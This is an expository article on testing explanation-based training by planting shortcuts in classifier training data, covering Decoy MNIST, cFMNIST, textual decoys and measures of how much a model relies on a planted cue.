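# Testing explanation-based training with planted shortcuts

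## What a planted shortcut can show about explanation-based training

Explanation-based training is a family of machine-learning methods in which people label each training example and also mark which parts of the input should, or should not, decide the label. The usual aim is to keep a classifier from relying on accidents of its training data, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. To test whether this works, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word, a coloured patch or a background that predicts the label. They train a model with and without the extra guidance, then change the shortcut to see whether the predictions change. Researchers have run such tests since 2017, mostly on small image and text classifiers. The tests provide evidence on whether training on explanations changes what a model does or only the explanation it displays.

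### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails on the task people had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort the pictures by shape, but a rule based on position fits them just as well, and so does a rule that counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted shape.

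The cue (here, position) is distinct from the shortcut (the rule that sorts by position), since a cue can be in the data without any model using it. When cue and class always occur together, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls perfect confounding, the training labels give no basis for preferring the intended feature. The outcome then depends on other factors, above all which feature the network learns more easily. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small two-layer network whose true task is the exclusive-or problem (answer yes when exactly one of two conditions holds) and whose data also contain a simpler, misleading pattern. The misleading feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is at its maximum.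 The proof covers one simplified model, but it fits what happened with the stars and moons.

### Attributions, rationales and masks

Correcting a shortcut through explanations requires an explanation that a computer can calculate. This is usually an attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to measure how much the feature contributed to a prediction. When the input is a picture, the scores can be drawn over it as a heat map, also known as a saliency map.

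The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, treat it as a first-order description of the model near a given input: a large value marks a feature whose change would alter the prediction. A toy model makes this concrete. Let the probability of "star" depend on a shape feature $s$ and a cue $c$:

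$$p = \sigma(w_s s + w_c c), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial c} = p(1-p)\,w_c$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ set how strongly the model uses each feature. The gradient grows with $w_c$, as an attribution should. But it also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an undecided model and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The same dependence on the cue therefore gets a score about 25 times smaller when the model is that confident than when it is undecided. Ross and colleagues acknowledge more generally that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary.

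Other attribution methods blank out parts of the input and record the effect, or fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one example. Methods can disagree even about the same model and the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which one common method gives a certain word the highest score and two others give it the lowest. An attribution can therefore be wrong about the model.

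Explanation-based training compares the model's explanation with a rationale, which marks the parts of the input that should decide the label. A person or a program can supply the rationale, for example by outlining a leaf or underlining words. For training, the rationale becomes a mask, an array of zeros and ones with one entry per input feature. The ones mark features the model should ignore in the work of Ross and colleagues and in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), but they mark the object that should decide the label in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026).

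### The loss, and the inference behind it

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Explanation-based training in its classical form adds a second term to it:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda \, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big)$$

The first term measures how far the predictions $f(X)$ are from the labels $Y$. In the second, $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures the mismatch between the explanation produced by the attribution method $\xi$ and the target $\tilde{E}$ that people supply. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is zero, training is ordinary. Raising $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on matching the target, even if the model then makes more labelling errors. Ross and colleagues found that a very large weight makes the first term negligible and leaves the model guessing at random.

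The mismatch can take the form of a penalty, which lowers attribution on features that the mask marks irrelevant, or a reward, which raises attribution on the relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) adds that people usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than a right one. It also points out that neither form is complete, because a model that stops relying on one wrong reason may start relying on another, and a model with high attribution on the right region may still use the cue.

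Experimenters can also use a rationale in training without an explanation of the model. In rationale-based augmentation, they alter the inputs. For instance, they might cut out the object, place it on a neutral background and train the model on that picture too. Augmentation changes the data the model learns from, whereas the explanation penalty acts on a description of the model. Comparing the two methods is useful because both start from the same rationale.

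Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behaviour, then constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. The argument has force for input gradients, because the gradient is a derivative of the function that makes the predictions, so changing the gradient requires changing the function. But training only has to change the function enough to lower the penalty, which is computed only on the training examples. The explanations must also be faithful to the model that comes out of training. An attribution method may describe an ordinary network well but describe a network badly after thousands of training steps spent making that same attribution small in one place.

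### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people conflate when they call an explanation "good". Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and experiments usually measure it as agreement with the evidence people marked as correct. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model actually uses.

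One sentence shows the difference. Bastings and colleagues plant artificial tokens such as "#0" and "#1" in film reviews so that the token gives away the label. Suppose that "#0" goes with negative reviews, and that a model trained on such data reads:

> A dull #0 and lifeless film.

The model correctly answers "negative". An explanation that highlights "dull" and "lifeless" is plausible, because a person would choose those words. But if the model relied on the token "#0", that explanation is unfaithful, and the faithful one highlights "#0", which looks absurd. If the answer changes to "positive" when only "#0" is replaced with "#1", the model relied on the token.

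Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human gold labels are no better, because they record what the model should do rather than what it does. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, since it simplifies the model and must be wrong for some inputs. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

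If the explanation penalty in the loss above uses a human rationale as its target, it optimises plausibility. High agreement with the rationale after training is then a sign that the optimisation worked, and it is evidence about the model's behaviour only to the extent that the attribution is still faithful.

### Three outcomes that can look alike

Suppose training with the penalty has met its objective of bringing the attribution on a planted cue close to zero. Three quite different models could produce that result.

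| What training did | Attribution on the cue | Predictions when only the cue changes | Accuracy on the object without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model dropped the cue | Low | Stay the same | Kept or improved |
| The explanation changed, but the cue stayed in use | Low | Change | Often poor |
| The model dropped the cue and useful features with it | Low | Stay the same | Reduced |

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square planted in one corner. They reported that the penalty restored test accuracy to the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

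Heo and colleagues drew a small two-feature example of a model that keeps relying on the cue. The gradient along the cue is nearly zero at every training point, but the boundary between the classes bends elsewhere, so changing the cue still changes the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues found a milder version on pictures of clothing with planted patches, backgrounds and colour casts. Objectives that act on attributions raised the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the cue assigned at random rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Because training can correct a model weakly, actual models can fall between the rows of the table.

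The loss of useful features is easy to overlook because the model does rely less on the cue, or no longer relies on it at all. In their own version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty reduced the contribution of the digit as well as that of the planted half of the image. They suspect that the penalty smoothed the whole function too much. Dembinsky and colleagues found the same pattern with an augmentation objective that trains the model to make an uncertain prediction when a picture contains no object. In some settings, accuracy fell on pictures with only the cue, but it often fell on pictures with only the object too.

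A model's behaviour can also improve while its explanation does not. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained a network to count crosses in images where a planted box revealed the answer. They trained one version only on images with the pixels outside the crosses shuffled, so it could not learn to use the box. It generalised well to complete images, but its attribution maps still highlighted the box, so anyone judging the model by those maps would have rejected it.

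### What ordinary data cannot settle

With ordinary data, we mostly cannot fill in the last two columns of the table. Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches are a known misleading cue. They penalised attribution to the patches, as measured by a method called Grad-CAM. Attribution in the patch region, measured by the same method, fell from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent, while test accuracy was 88.4 per cent with or without the penalty. These figures fit several explanations. The network may have stopped using the patches, which had never mattered much for test accuracy, or it may still have used them. It may also have switched to another cue, since heat maps for a network trained with a related penalty highlighted dark corners in the photographs, which nobody had marked as a cue.

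More test data of the same kind would not help, because the cue predicts the label there too, so rules that use it score as well as rules that do not. Researchers also cannot directly observe a model's decision process, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and researchers' conclusions can vary with the task and the model. A more basic obstacle, according to Bastings and colleagues, is that usually nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

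Planting the cue removes much of this uncertainty. The experimenters know where the cue is, so the mask is correct and needs no manual annotation. They can reassign the cue at random, which removes its correlation with the label without changing the rest of the input. They can also test the model on the object without the cue, or on the cue without the object. In each case they measure the model's predictions, so the results don't depend on an attribution method being right.

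Researchers who plant a shortcut can also check that the model has learned it before they try to remove it. Bastings and colleagues built test sets in which only the planted tokens determine the label. Models trained on data with the tokens scored at least 99.7 per cent on these sets, while models trained on the original reviews and comments scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The gap shows that the first group had learned the planted rule. Without such a check, a good result after explanation-based training is weak evidence that the training worked, because a model that never used the cue would pass the same test regardless of the penalty. Dembinsky and colleagues found that guidance improved accuracy little or not at all where the planted cue was weak or absent, because the unguided model hardly relied on it.

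## How a shortcut is planted in training data

Whether a model learns a planted rule, and how hard that rule is to remove afterwards, depends on how the experimenters build the data. They choose the kind of cue, how reliably it predicts the label and whether it always appears in the same place. They also choose whether the cue can be removed without damaging the real evidence, and how easy it is to learn compared with the intended task. Because of these choices, the same training method can succeed on one planted cue and fail on another.

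### Decoy MNIST, step by step

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Ross and colleagues turned it into Decoy MNIST as follows:

1. Pick one of the four corners of a training image at random.
2. Fill a square of 4 by 4 pixels in that corner with a single shade of grey. For an image of the digit $y$, the shade is $255 - 25y$. A 0 gets a white square (255), a 3 gets 180, a 7 gets 80 and a 9 gets a dark 30.
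3. Leave the digit and its label as they are.
4. Add squares to the test images too, but choose the shades at random, whatever the digit.

The square covers 16 of 784 pixels, or about 2 per cent of the image, but in training its shade always identifies the label. At test time, a 7 may have a square of shade 180, which appeared only with 3s in training. Ross and colleagues show a 7 that their network classified as a 3 because of the square. The network had two small hidden layers. On plain MNIST, it reached 98 per cent accuracy in training and 96 per cent at test. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent at test.

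Putting the square in a random corner makes the rule only slightly harder to learn, because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image and the other three corners are nearly always black. A network that adds up the pixels in all four corners gets $16 \times (255 - 25y)$ wherever the square is. The shortcut should also be easy to drop, at least in principle, because the corners contain almost nothing of the digit and a network could set its weights on them to zero and lose very little.

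### Different datasets with the same name

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, kept the size of the square and the formula for its shade, but put a square in every corner. The squares cover about 8 per cent of the image and never move. They used a Bayesian convolutional network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. The network scored 98.7 per cent when they trained and tested it without squares, and 72.5 per cent with them.

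Heo and colleagues changed much more. In their version, half of the image is a simple colour cue that reveals the label, and the other half is the digit. The halves swap places at random. A network can no longer avoid the cue by ignoring certain pixels, because a pixel that belongs to the cue in one image belongs to the digit in another, so it has to distinguish the two halves. Without guidance, their network scored 15.1 per cent, where guessing would give 10. They made the task harder because existing methods had all done equally well on the Decoy MNIST in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020).

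It would be a mistake to read 55, 72.5 and 15.1 per cent as three measurements of the same thing. One difference is the test itself. Ross and colleagues, like Bekkemoen and Langseth, choose the test shades at random, so a shade can agree with the digit by luck. Heo and colleagues always make the cue point to a wrong digit. Suppose a network follows the cue on 48 per cent of images and reads the digit with 96 per cent accuracy on the rest. If the random shades come from the same ten values as in training, its accuracy is

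$$0.48 \times 0.10 + 0.52 \times 0.96 \approx 0.55.$$

When the cue always misleads, the first term disappears and the same network scores about 50 per cent. The test rule can therefore change the score of the same model by several points, but it cannot explain the gap between 55 and 15. The size and placement of the cue probably matter more, and the choice of network, which differs across all three papers, may too. None of the papers varies these factors one at a time.

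Researchers also use different validation data to choose between trained models. Bekkemoen and Langseth set aside a tenth of the training images, in which the squares still reveal the digit. Heo and colleagues validated on images with a misleading cue, so their selection favours models that ignore it. This is a considerable advantage that someone with only the original, biased data would not have.

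The two later papers also make nearly opposite claims about randomness. Bekkemoen and Langseth write that their rule is harder to correct because it has no randomness, while Heo and colleagues write that swapping the halves at random makes the cue harder to ignore. Both could be right, since a cue that never moves is easier to learn and one that trades places with the digit is harder to mask out. Neither paper tests its claim by comparing fixed and moving versions of the same cue.

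### Separable and entangled cues

A planted cue is separable if someone can remove or change it without altering the evidence for the label. Clear examples are the grey square in a black corner and a cue that has its own columns in a table. Ross and colleagues built such a table by joining two small datasets. Each row held 30 measurements from a breast-cancer dataset and four measurements of an iris flower, with one species of iris for each diagnosis. Their network averaged 92 per cent accuracy on test rows, but 81 per cent after they removed the flower columns.

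An entangled cue shares its features with the real evidence. In ColorMNIST, which Rieger and colleagues used, the misleading signal is the colour of the digit itself. The same pixels show the colour and the shape, so a pixel mask cannot mark the colour as irrelevant without also marking the shape. Rieger and colleagues worked around this by specifying that only interactions between pixels should count, not single pixels, because one pixel is enough to show the colour but not the shape. Whether a cue is separable thus depends partly on the form of the guidance. Turning the pictures grey would also remove most of the colour.

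Dembinsky and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark, cFMNIST, to include both kinds of cue. They take a picture of a piece of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection, cut out the object by keeping the pixels above a brightness threshold, resize and rotate it, and paste it at a random place on a photograph from another collection, CIFAR-10. The cut-out also serves as the object mask. They then plant one of three cues:

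- **Patch.** A coloured square always sits in the upper-left corner. It imitates the markers and border artefacts in photographs of skin lesions.
- **Background.** The category of the photograph goes with the type of clothing, so that sandals, say, appear mostly on pictures of ships. This imitates datasets in which objects tend to appear in typical surroundings.
- **Colour cast.** A tint that depends on the type of clothing covers the whole picture, as might happen when hospitals use different equipment.

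A fourth, clean version has the same objects and backgrounds but no planted correlation.

The object mask separates the patch and the background from the clothing, but not the colour cast, which tints the object too. When a shoe is cut out of a picture to leave only the background, the hole still has the shape of a shoe, and a model could predict the label from the outline. When Dembinsky and colleagues train a model on pictures without the object, they therefore cover the area with a circle large enough to hide the outline.

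Bekkemoen and Langseth point out that if people knew the irrelevant features before training, they could clean the data instead of using a new training method. This is true of a separable cue such as a grey square, which anyone could remove by painting the corners black. A planted separable cue is still useful for checking whether a method works at all, but success on it does not show that the method was needed. Entangled cues are closer to the cases where cleaning is difficult, and they also make it harder to tell the model what to ignore.

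### Strength and ease

In every version of Decoy MNIST above, the cue agrees with the label in all training images, so the two are perfectly confounded. In cFMNIST, the cue matches the clothing with probability $p$, which is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Each training set has 20,000 images, so about 1,000 have a mismatched cue when $p$ is 0.95, and about 10,000 do when it is 0.5. A model that relied on the cue alone would get those images wrong, so ordinary training pushes it somewhat towards using the clothing as well.

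There are ten types of clothing, so at $p = 0.1$ the cue matches the label only by chance and carries no information about it. Dembinsky and colleagues use this value for their randomised-cue test set and keep the training correlation in a second test set. Each set has 5,000 images.

What a network learns depends on the type of cue as well as its strength. Dembinsky and colleagues tested an unguided network on pictures with only the object and pictures with only the cue. With the patch, the network did better on the cue than on the object at every strength, even at 0.5. With the background and the colour cast, it relied mostly on the object at 0.5, and relied mostly on the cue only as the correlation became strong. This is probably because the patch has a plain colour in a fixed place, whereas the network has to recognise what a background shows, and a tint mixes with the colours already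 in the photograph.

Ross and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration of the role of ease of learning, using a toy dataset of 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither condition holds. Either rule alone classifies every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from random weights.

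These differences affect how later results should be interpreted. If the cue is much easier to learn than the task, as in the half-image version of Decoy MNIST, an unguided network may learn almost nothing about the digits. The correction must then get the network to learn the task as well as stop using the cue.

### Planting a cue in text

A text has no empty corner. An added word becomes part of a sentence, and it may look odd there. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, therefore set out what a planted cue, or decoy, should be like in text. They describe a decoy $d$ with three quantities. Let $X$ be the dataset and $X^d$ the examples that contain the decoy:

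$$a_d = |X^d|, \qquad p_d = \frac{\max_k \, |\{x_i \in X^d : y_i = k\}|}{a_d}, \qquad c_d = \frac{a_d}{|X|}$$

Applicability, $a_d$, is the number of examples that contain the decoy. Productivity, $p_d$, is the share of those examples that have label $k$, the most common label among them. Coverage, $c_d$, is the share of all examples in the dataset that contain the decoy.

Consider an invented pair of hotel reviews, the first positive and the second negative:

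> Our room on Tuesday was clean.
>
> Our room on Friday was dirty.

Suppose experimenters plant "Tuesday" in 200 of 1,000 reviews, and 190 of those 200 are positive. The decoy's applicability is 200, its productivity is 0.95 and its coverage is 0.2. If there are two equally common labels, a word unrelated to the label has a productivity of about 0.5.

Idahl and colleagues also ask that a decoy be adoptable and natural. A decoy is adoptable if a model has reason to learn it. Its rule must be either simpler or much more productive than the honest ones, and the data must contain enough examples of it. "Tuesday" probably qualifies, because this one word determines the label in a fifth of the reviews, while "clean" might occur in only a few dozen. Adoptability also depends on the model. Suppose positive reviewers arrived on Tuesday and left on Friday, and negative reviewers did the reverse. A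 model that only counts words could not learn this rule, because both words would occur equally often under both labels and only their order would predict the label.

A natural decoy is one that could occur in real data and that people would not notice by reading a few examples. Both hotel sentences are grammatical, and guests do mention weekdays. Idahl and colleagues note that the indicator words Rieger and colleagues inserted at random places in film reviews are not natural, because they break the grammar. Idahl and colleagues planted a more natural cue by deleting every negative training example that contained the word "movie", so that the word appeared only in positive ones. On test examples with "movie", the model got 47.5 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

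They suggest that the usual way to verify that a model has adopted a decoy is to test it on the original data and look for a substantial drop in accuracy. The "movie" example shows why coverage matters for this check. Fewer than 3.3 per cent of the examples contained the word, so even a complete failure on them would have lowered overall accuracy by at most 3.3 points, which could easily have been missed.

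The same quantities help to compare datasets in which "strength" is defined differently. For *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed the word "honestly" from Yelp reviews and then put it back at the start of randomly chosen sentences. The probability of adding it was 0 for one-star reviews, 25 per cent for two stars, and so on up to 100 per cent for five stars. They multiplied these probabilities by a strength of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6. If all five ratings are equally common, 40 per cent of the reviews with the word have five stars at any of these strengths, but coverage falls from 50 per cent of reviews at strength 1.0 to 30 per cent at 0.6. In cFMNIST every picture has a cue, so coverage stays at 100 per cent and the strength $p$ changes the productivity instead.

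Zhou and colleagues also planted cues that are less tied to a single word. In one version, they drew from 15 expressions, such as "frankly speaking", instead of using only "honestly". In another, they opened each review with a sentence about where the reviewer wrote it. This sentence named a country more often for high ratings and a city more often for low ones. The test reviews named countries and cities that had not appeared in training, so a model could use the cue only if it had learned the category. They also made style a cue by having a language model rewrite the reviews in formal or casual English. Like a colour cast in an image, style affects the whole review, including the words that express the opinion.

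For their main test, Zhou and colleagues reversed the probabilities, so that a one-star review always contained the cue and a five-star review never did. They did the same with short texts labelled by emotion. On these, the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, fell from 91.4 per cent on ordinary test texts to 20.3 per cent on reversed ones when the cue was "honestly", and from 91.0 to 50.2 per cent with the 15 expressions. The probabilities were the same for both cues, so the smaller drop suggests that the varied cue was harder to learn or apply.

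### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Planted cue | Strength in training | Separable from the evidence? | Test condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues | Grey square in one random corner | Shade always gives the digit | Yes | Random shade |
| Decoy MNIST, Bekkemoen and Langseth | Grey squares in all four corners | Shade always gives the digit | Yes | Random shades |
| Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues | Half of the image, on either side | Cue reveals the digit | Yes, with a separate mask for each image | Cue always points to a wrong digit |
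| cFMNIST patch, Dembinsky and colleagues | Coloured square in the upper-left corner | Matches in 50, 80 or 95% of images | Yes | Matches in 10%, as by chance |
| cFMNIST background | Category of the background photograph | Same | Yes, with the object mask | Same |
| cFMNIST colour | Tint over the whole picture | Same | No | Same |
| Film reviews, Idahl and colleagues | The word "movie" | Always positive, in under 3.3% of examples | Yes | Original examples with the word |
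| Yelp reviews, Zhou and colleagues | The word "honestly" | Added to 0–100% of reviews, rising with the rating, times 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6 | Yes | Probabilities reversed |
| Yelp reviews, rewritten | Formal or casual style | Formal style more likely as the rating rises, on the same scale | No | Probabilities reversed |

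## How reliance on the planted cue is measured

A model trained on data with a planted cue may not use that cue as a shortcut. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) observe that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Reliance is therefore a property of a particular trained model, and experimenters cannot infer it from the dataset alone. They also have to measure it again after any attempt to remove the shortcut, because retraining produces a different model.

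### Scrambling the cue

Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on a feature by comparing two losses. The first, $e_{\text{orig}}$, is the model's ordinary expected loss. For the second, they draw two examples, $a$ and $b$, independently. They take the feature of interest $X_1$ from $a$, and the label $Y$ and all other features $X_2$ from $b$:

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f, (Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big), \qquad MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

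If $X_1$ is the planted cue, this switch gives each input the cue from another input. Each cue value stays as common as before, but the cue no longer carries information about the label. A ratio of 1 means that the switch leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

Fisher and colleagues note that reliance could also be defined as the difference between the two losses. For planted cues, the difference is easier to interpret than the ratio, because a model that uses a perfect cue makes almost no errors while the cue is intact, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Ross and colleagues' network was wrong on 0.4 per cent of the Decoy MNIST training images and on 45 per cent of the test images, where the shades were random. The ratio of these error rates is about 112 and the difference is 44.6 points. If the network had been wrong on 4 per cent of the training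 images, the ratio would have been about 11 and the difference 41 points.

As Dembinsky and colleagues made the cue in cFMNIST stronger, the unguided network's accuracy rose on the test set that kept the training correlation and fell on the test set with randomised cues, as expected of a network that uses the cue. They also point out that a loss of accuracy on the correlated set after guidance is not simply a failure, because the cue still predicts the label there and a model that stops using it can become less accurate.

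### Estimating how often a model follows the cue

The earlier calculation for Decoy MNIST assumed that a network follows the cue on 48 per cent of images. Turned round, the same reasoning gives a rough estimate of that share from an accuracy gap. Let a ten-class model follow the cue on a share $r$ of inputs and read the object with accuracy $a$ on the rest. If the intact cue always gives the right answer, and a random cue gives it one time in ten, then

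$$A_{\text{intact}} = r + (1-r)a, \qquad A_{\text{random}} = 0.1r + (1-r)a, \qquad A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{random}} = 0.9r.$$

The unknown accuracy $a$ cancels out. For Decoy MNIST, the gap between 99.6 and 55 per cent gives $r = 0.446/0.9$, or about one half.

This is an idealised illustration, not a measurement. It compares a training figure with a test figure, and a network usually does somewhat better on images it was trained on. The same network lost two points between training and test on plain MNIST, and subtracting these from the gap lowers the estimate to 0.47. The calculation again assumes that the random shades come from the ten used in training. Most importantly, a real network combines evidence from the square and the digit instead of sorting images into two groups, so the square probably determines the answer more often when the digit is badly written.

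The formula also shows why raw gaps from different datasets are hard to compare. With $K$ equally common classes and a cue that matches the label with probability $p$ in the intact set, the gap is $(p - 1/K)\,r$. In cFMNIST, a gap of 20 points would mean an $r$ of about 0.24 when $p$ is 0.95, but 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. With two classes and a perfect cue, the gap is only $0.5r$, because a random cue is right half the time.

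### Misleading cues and worst groups

In a harsher test, the cue always points to a wrong answer, as in Heo and colleagues' Decoy MNIST. A model that only follows the cue scores zero, and the expected accuracy of the mixed model above is $(1-r)a$. Accuracy drops more than it does with a random cue, so weak reliance is easier to detect.

A network can improve on a score of zero without learning the task. Suppose that experimenters reverse the colours of ColorMNIST at test time, so that each digit has a colour that went with a different digit in training. An unguided network that goes by colour alone would score zero. A guided network that has collapsed and answers "3" to every image, whatever its colour or shape, would score about 10 per cent, because about a tenth of the images are 3s, and this would appear to be a ten-point improvement.

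Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the test group where the model does worst, can reveal such a collapse. Heo and colleagues group the Decoy MNIST test set by digit, so a network that always answers "3" gets a worst-group accuracy of zero. One of their unguided networks, a small vision transformer, averaged 10.0 per cent, which a constant answer could have produced. But its worst-group accuracy was 8.1 per cent, so its answers varied and were mostly wrong.

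Accuracy by group is a better measure of reliance on the shortcut when the groups are defined by both label and cue. In the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches occur only on non-cancerous images, so Heo and colleagues use three groups. Their unguided network correctly classified 96.5 per cent of non-cancerous images with a patch, 55.9 per cent of non-cancerous images without one, and 79.6 per cent of cancerous images. The average of the three, 77.3 per cent, does not show how poorly the network did on non-cancerous images without a patch.

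Worst-group accuracy can still rise for reasons unrelated to the cue. With a penalty on input gradients, accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch rose to 67.1 per cent, while accuracy on cancerous images fell to 63.2 per cent. A network that just answered "non-cancerous" more often would produce the same pattern, however much it relied on patches. The results also varied between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points for cancerous images.

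### Changing only the cue

A more direct test compares a model's answers to two versions of the same input that differ only in the cue. The share of inputs on which the answer changes measures reliance without labels. It also detects changes that don't affect accuracy. If a network calls a 7 a "3" with one grey square and a "9" with another, it is wrong both times, but the square affected its answer. Fisher and colleagues mention an earlier measure of this kind by Datta and colleagues, which records how much shuffling a feature changes predictions, whether or not the loss changes. Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, though, such as a fall in the probability of "7" from 0.95 to 0.60.

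Heo and colleagues edited ISIC images by filling each patch with its mean value, so that it resembled skin. They tested two networks whose training included altered versions of the masked pixels. The first trained on the most harmful alteration that a search could find, and the second on a calculated bound that covers every alteration within a set range. Their worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 64.4 and 64.2 per cent. But on non-cancerous images with a patch, removing the patch cut the first network's accuracy from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent and the second's from 98.5 to 81.6. Heo and colleagues conclude that the second is more robust to removing the cue. The edit suggests a difference that worst-group accuracy could not show, but the result is tentative because the standard deviations were about 17 points over three runs.

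Removing a cue can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. When Ross and colleagues removed the four iris measurements from their combined table, they still had to give the network a number in place of each one, and a substitute such as zero may be a value that no flower had. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the cue.

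The choice of substitute can change the conclusion. Heo and colleagues also trained networks to tell healthy from diseased leaves in photographs where the background helps to predict the label. They tested them with the background altered in several ways:

| Background at test time | Unguided network | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One average colour | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Mild noise added | 59.8% | 71.6% |
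| Strongest noise added | 55.8% | 56.1% |

With mild noise, the penalty seems to have made the network much less dependent on the background, but it seems to have made almost no difference with an average colour or strong noise. The large advantage in the middle row is uncertain because the unguided network's result with mild noise varied by about 12 points between runs. With strong noise, both networks score close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so the test can no longer be used to compare them.

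Swapping cues between inputs avoids blank or noisy regions but can still produce unfamiliar combinations. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, applies Fisher and colleagues' measure to human decisions. Vebman notes that shuffling breaks down when it pairs values that never occur together, because the data do not determine what the prediction for such a pair should be. In Decoy MNIST, a 7 with the shade assigned to 3 never occurs in training. The experimenters know the right answer is "7" because they defined the task, but nothing in the training data favours "7" over "3".

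Another approach is to remove the cue from the training data, train a new model and compare it with the original. Fisher and colleagues argue that this measures the training algorithm's reliance on the cue rather than either model's, because the result depends on both models. Retraining can show how well the network could do on the object alone, but not whether the original model has stopped using the shortcut.

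### Testing the object and the cue separately

For their object-only test, Dembinsky and colleagues keep the piece of clothing and replace everything else with the dataset's average background. For the cue-only test, they place the coloured patch or the tint on that average background, or keep the background photograph and fill in the area where the clothing was. The cue in this test always matches the label, whatever the correlation was in training, so a model that follows it perfectly can score 100 per cent. The foreground-preference score is the difference between the two accuracies:

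$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{cue only}}$$

$\Phi$ is positive when the model does better with the object alone and negative when it does better with the cue alone. It can rise because accuracy on the object improves or because accuracy on the cue falls, so Dembinsky and colleagues interpret it together with the two accuracies.

Four imaginary models show why this is necessary. Suppose that there are ten equally common classes, that the intact cue is always right, and that a model with nothing to go on guesses. In per cent, the models would score:

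| Model | Cue intact | Cue random | Cue misleading | Object only | Cue only | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the object | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| Uses only the cue | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Uses the cue if there is one, otherwise the object | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always gives the same answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The third model recognises every object, yet it follows the cue whenever a picture contains one. A model can therefore do well on the object alone and still follow the cue when both are present. $\Phi$ would rise by 90 points if guidance turned the second model into the fourth, even though the fourth has learned nothing.

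Heo and colleagues use a related measure, relative core sensitivity, that adjusts for overall accuracy. They add noise to the irrelevant region and record the accuracy $A_C$, then add noise to everything else and record $A_S$. With $\bar{A}$ as the mean of the two, the score is

$$RCS = 100 \times \frac{A_C - A_S}{2\min(\bar{A},\, 1-\bar{A})}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean. Accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent have a mean of 75, at which the gap can be at most 50 points, so their gap of 30 gives a score of 60. Accuracies of 60 and 30 per cent have the same gap and the same $\Phi$, but a score of only 33, because a gap of up to 90 points was possible.

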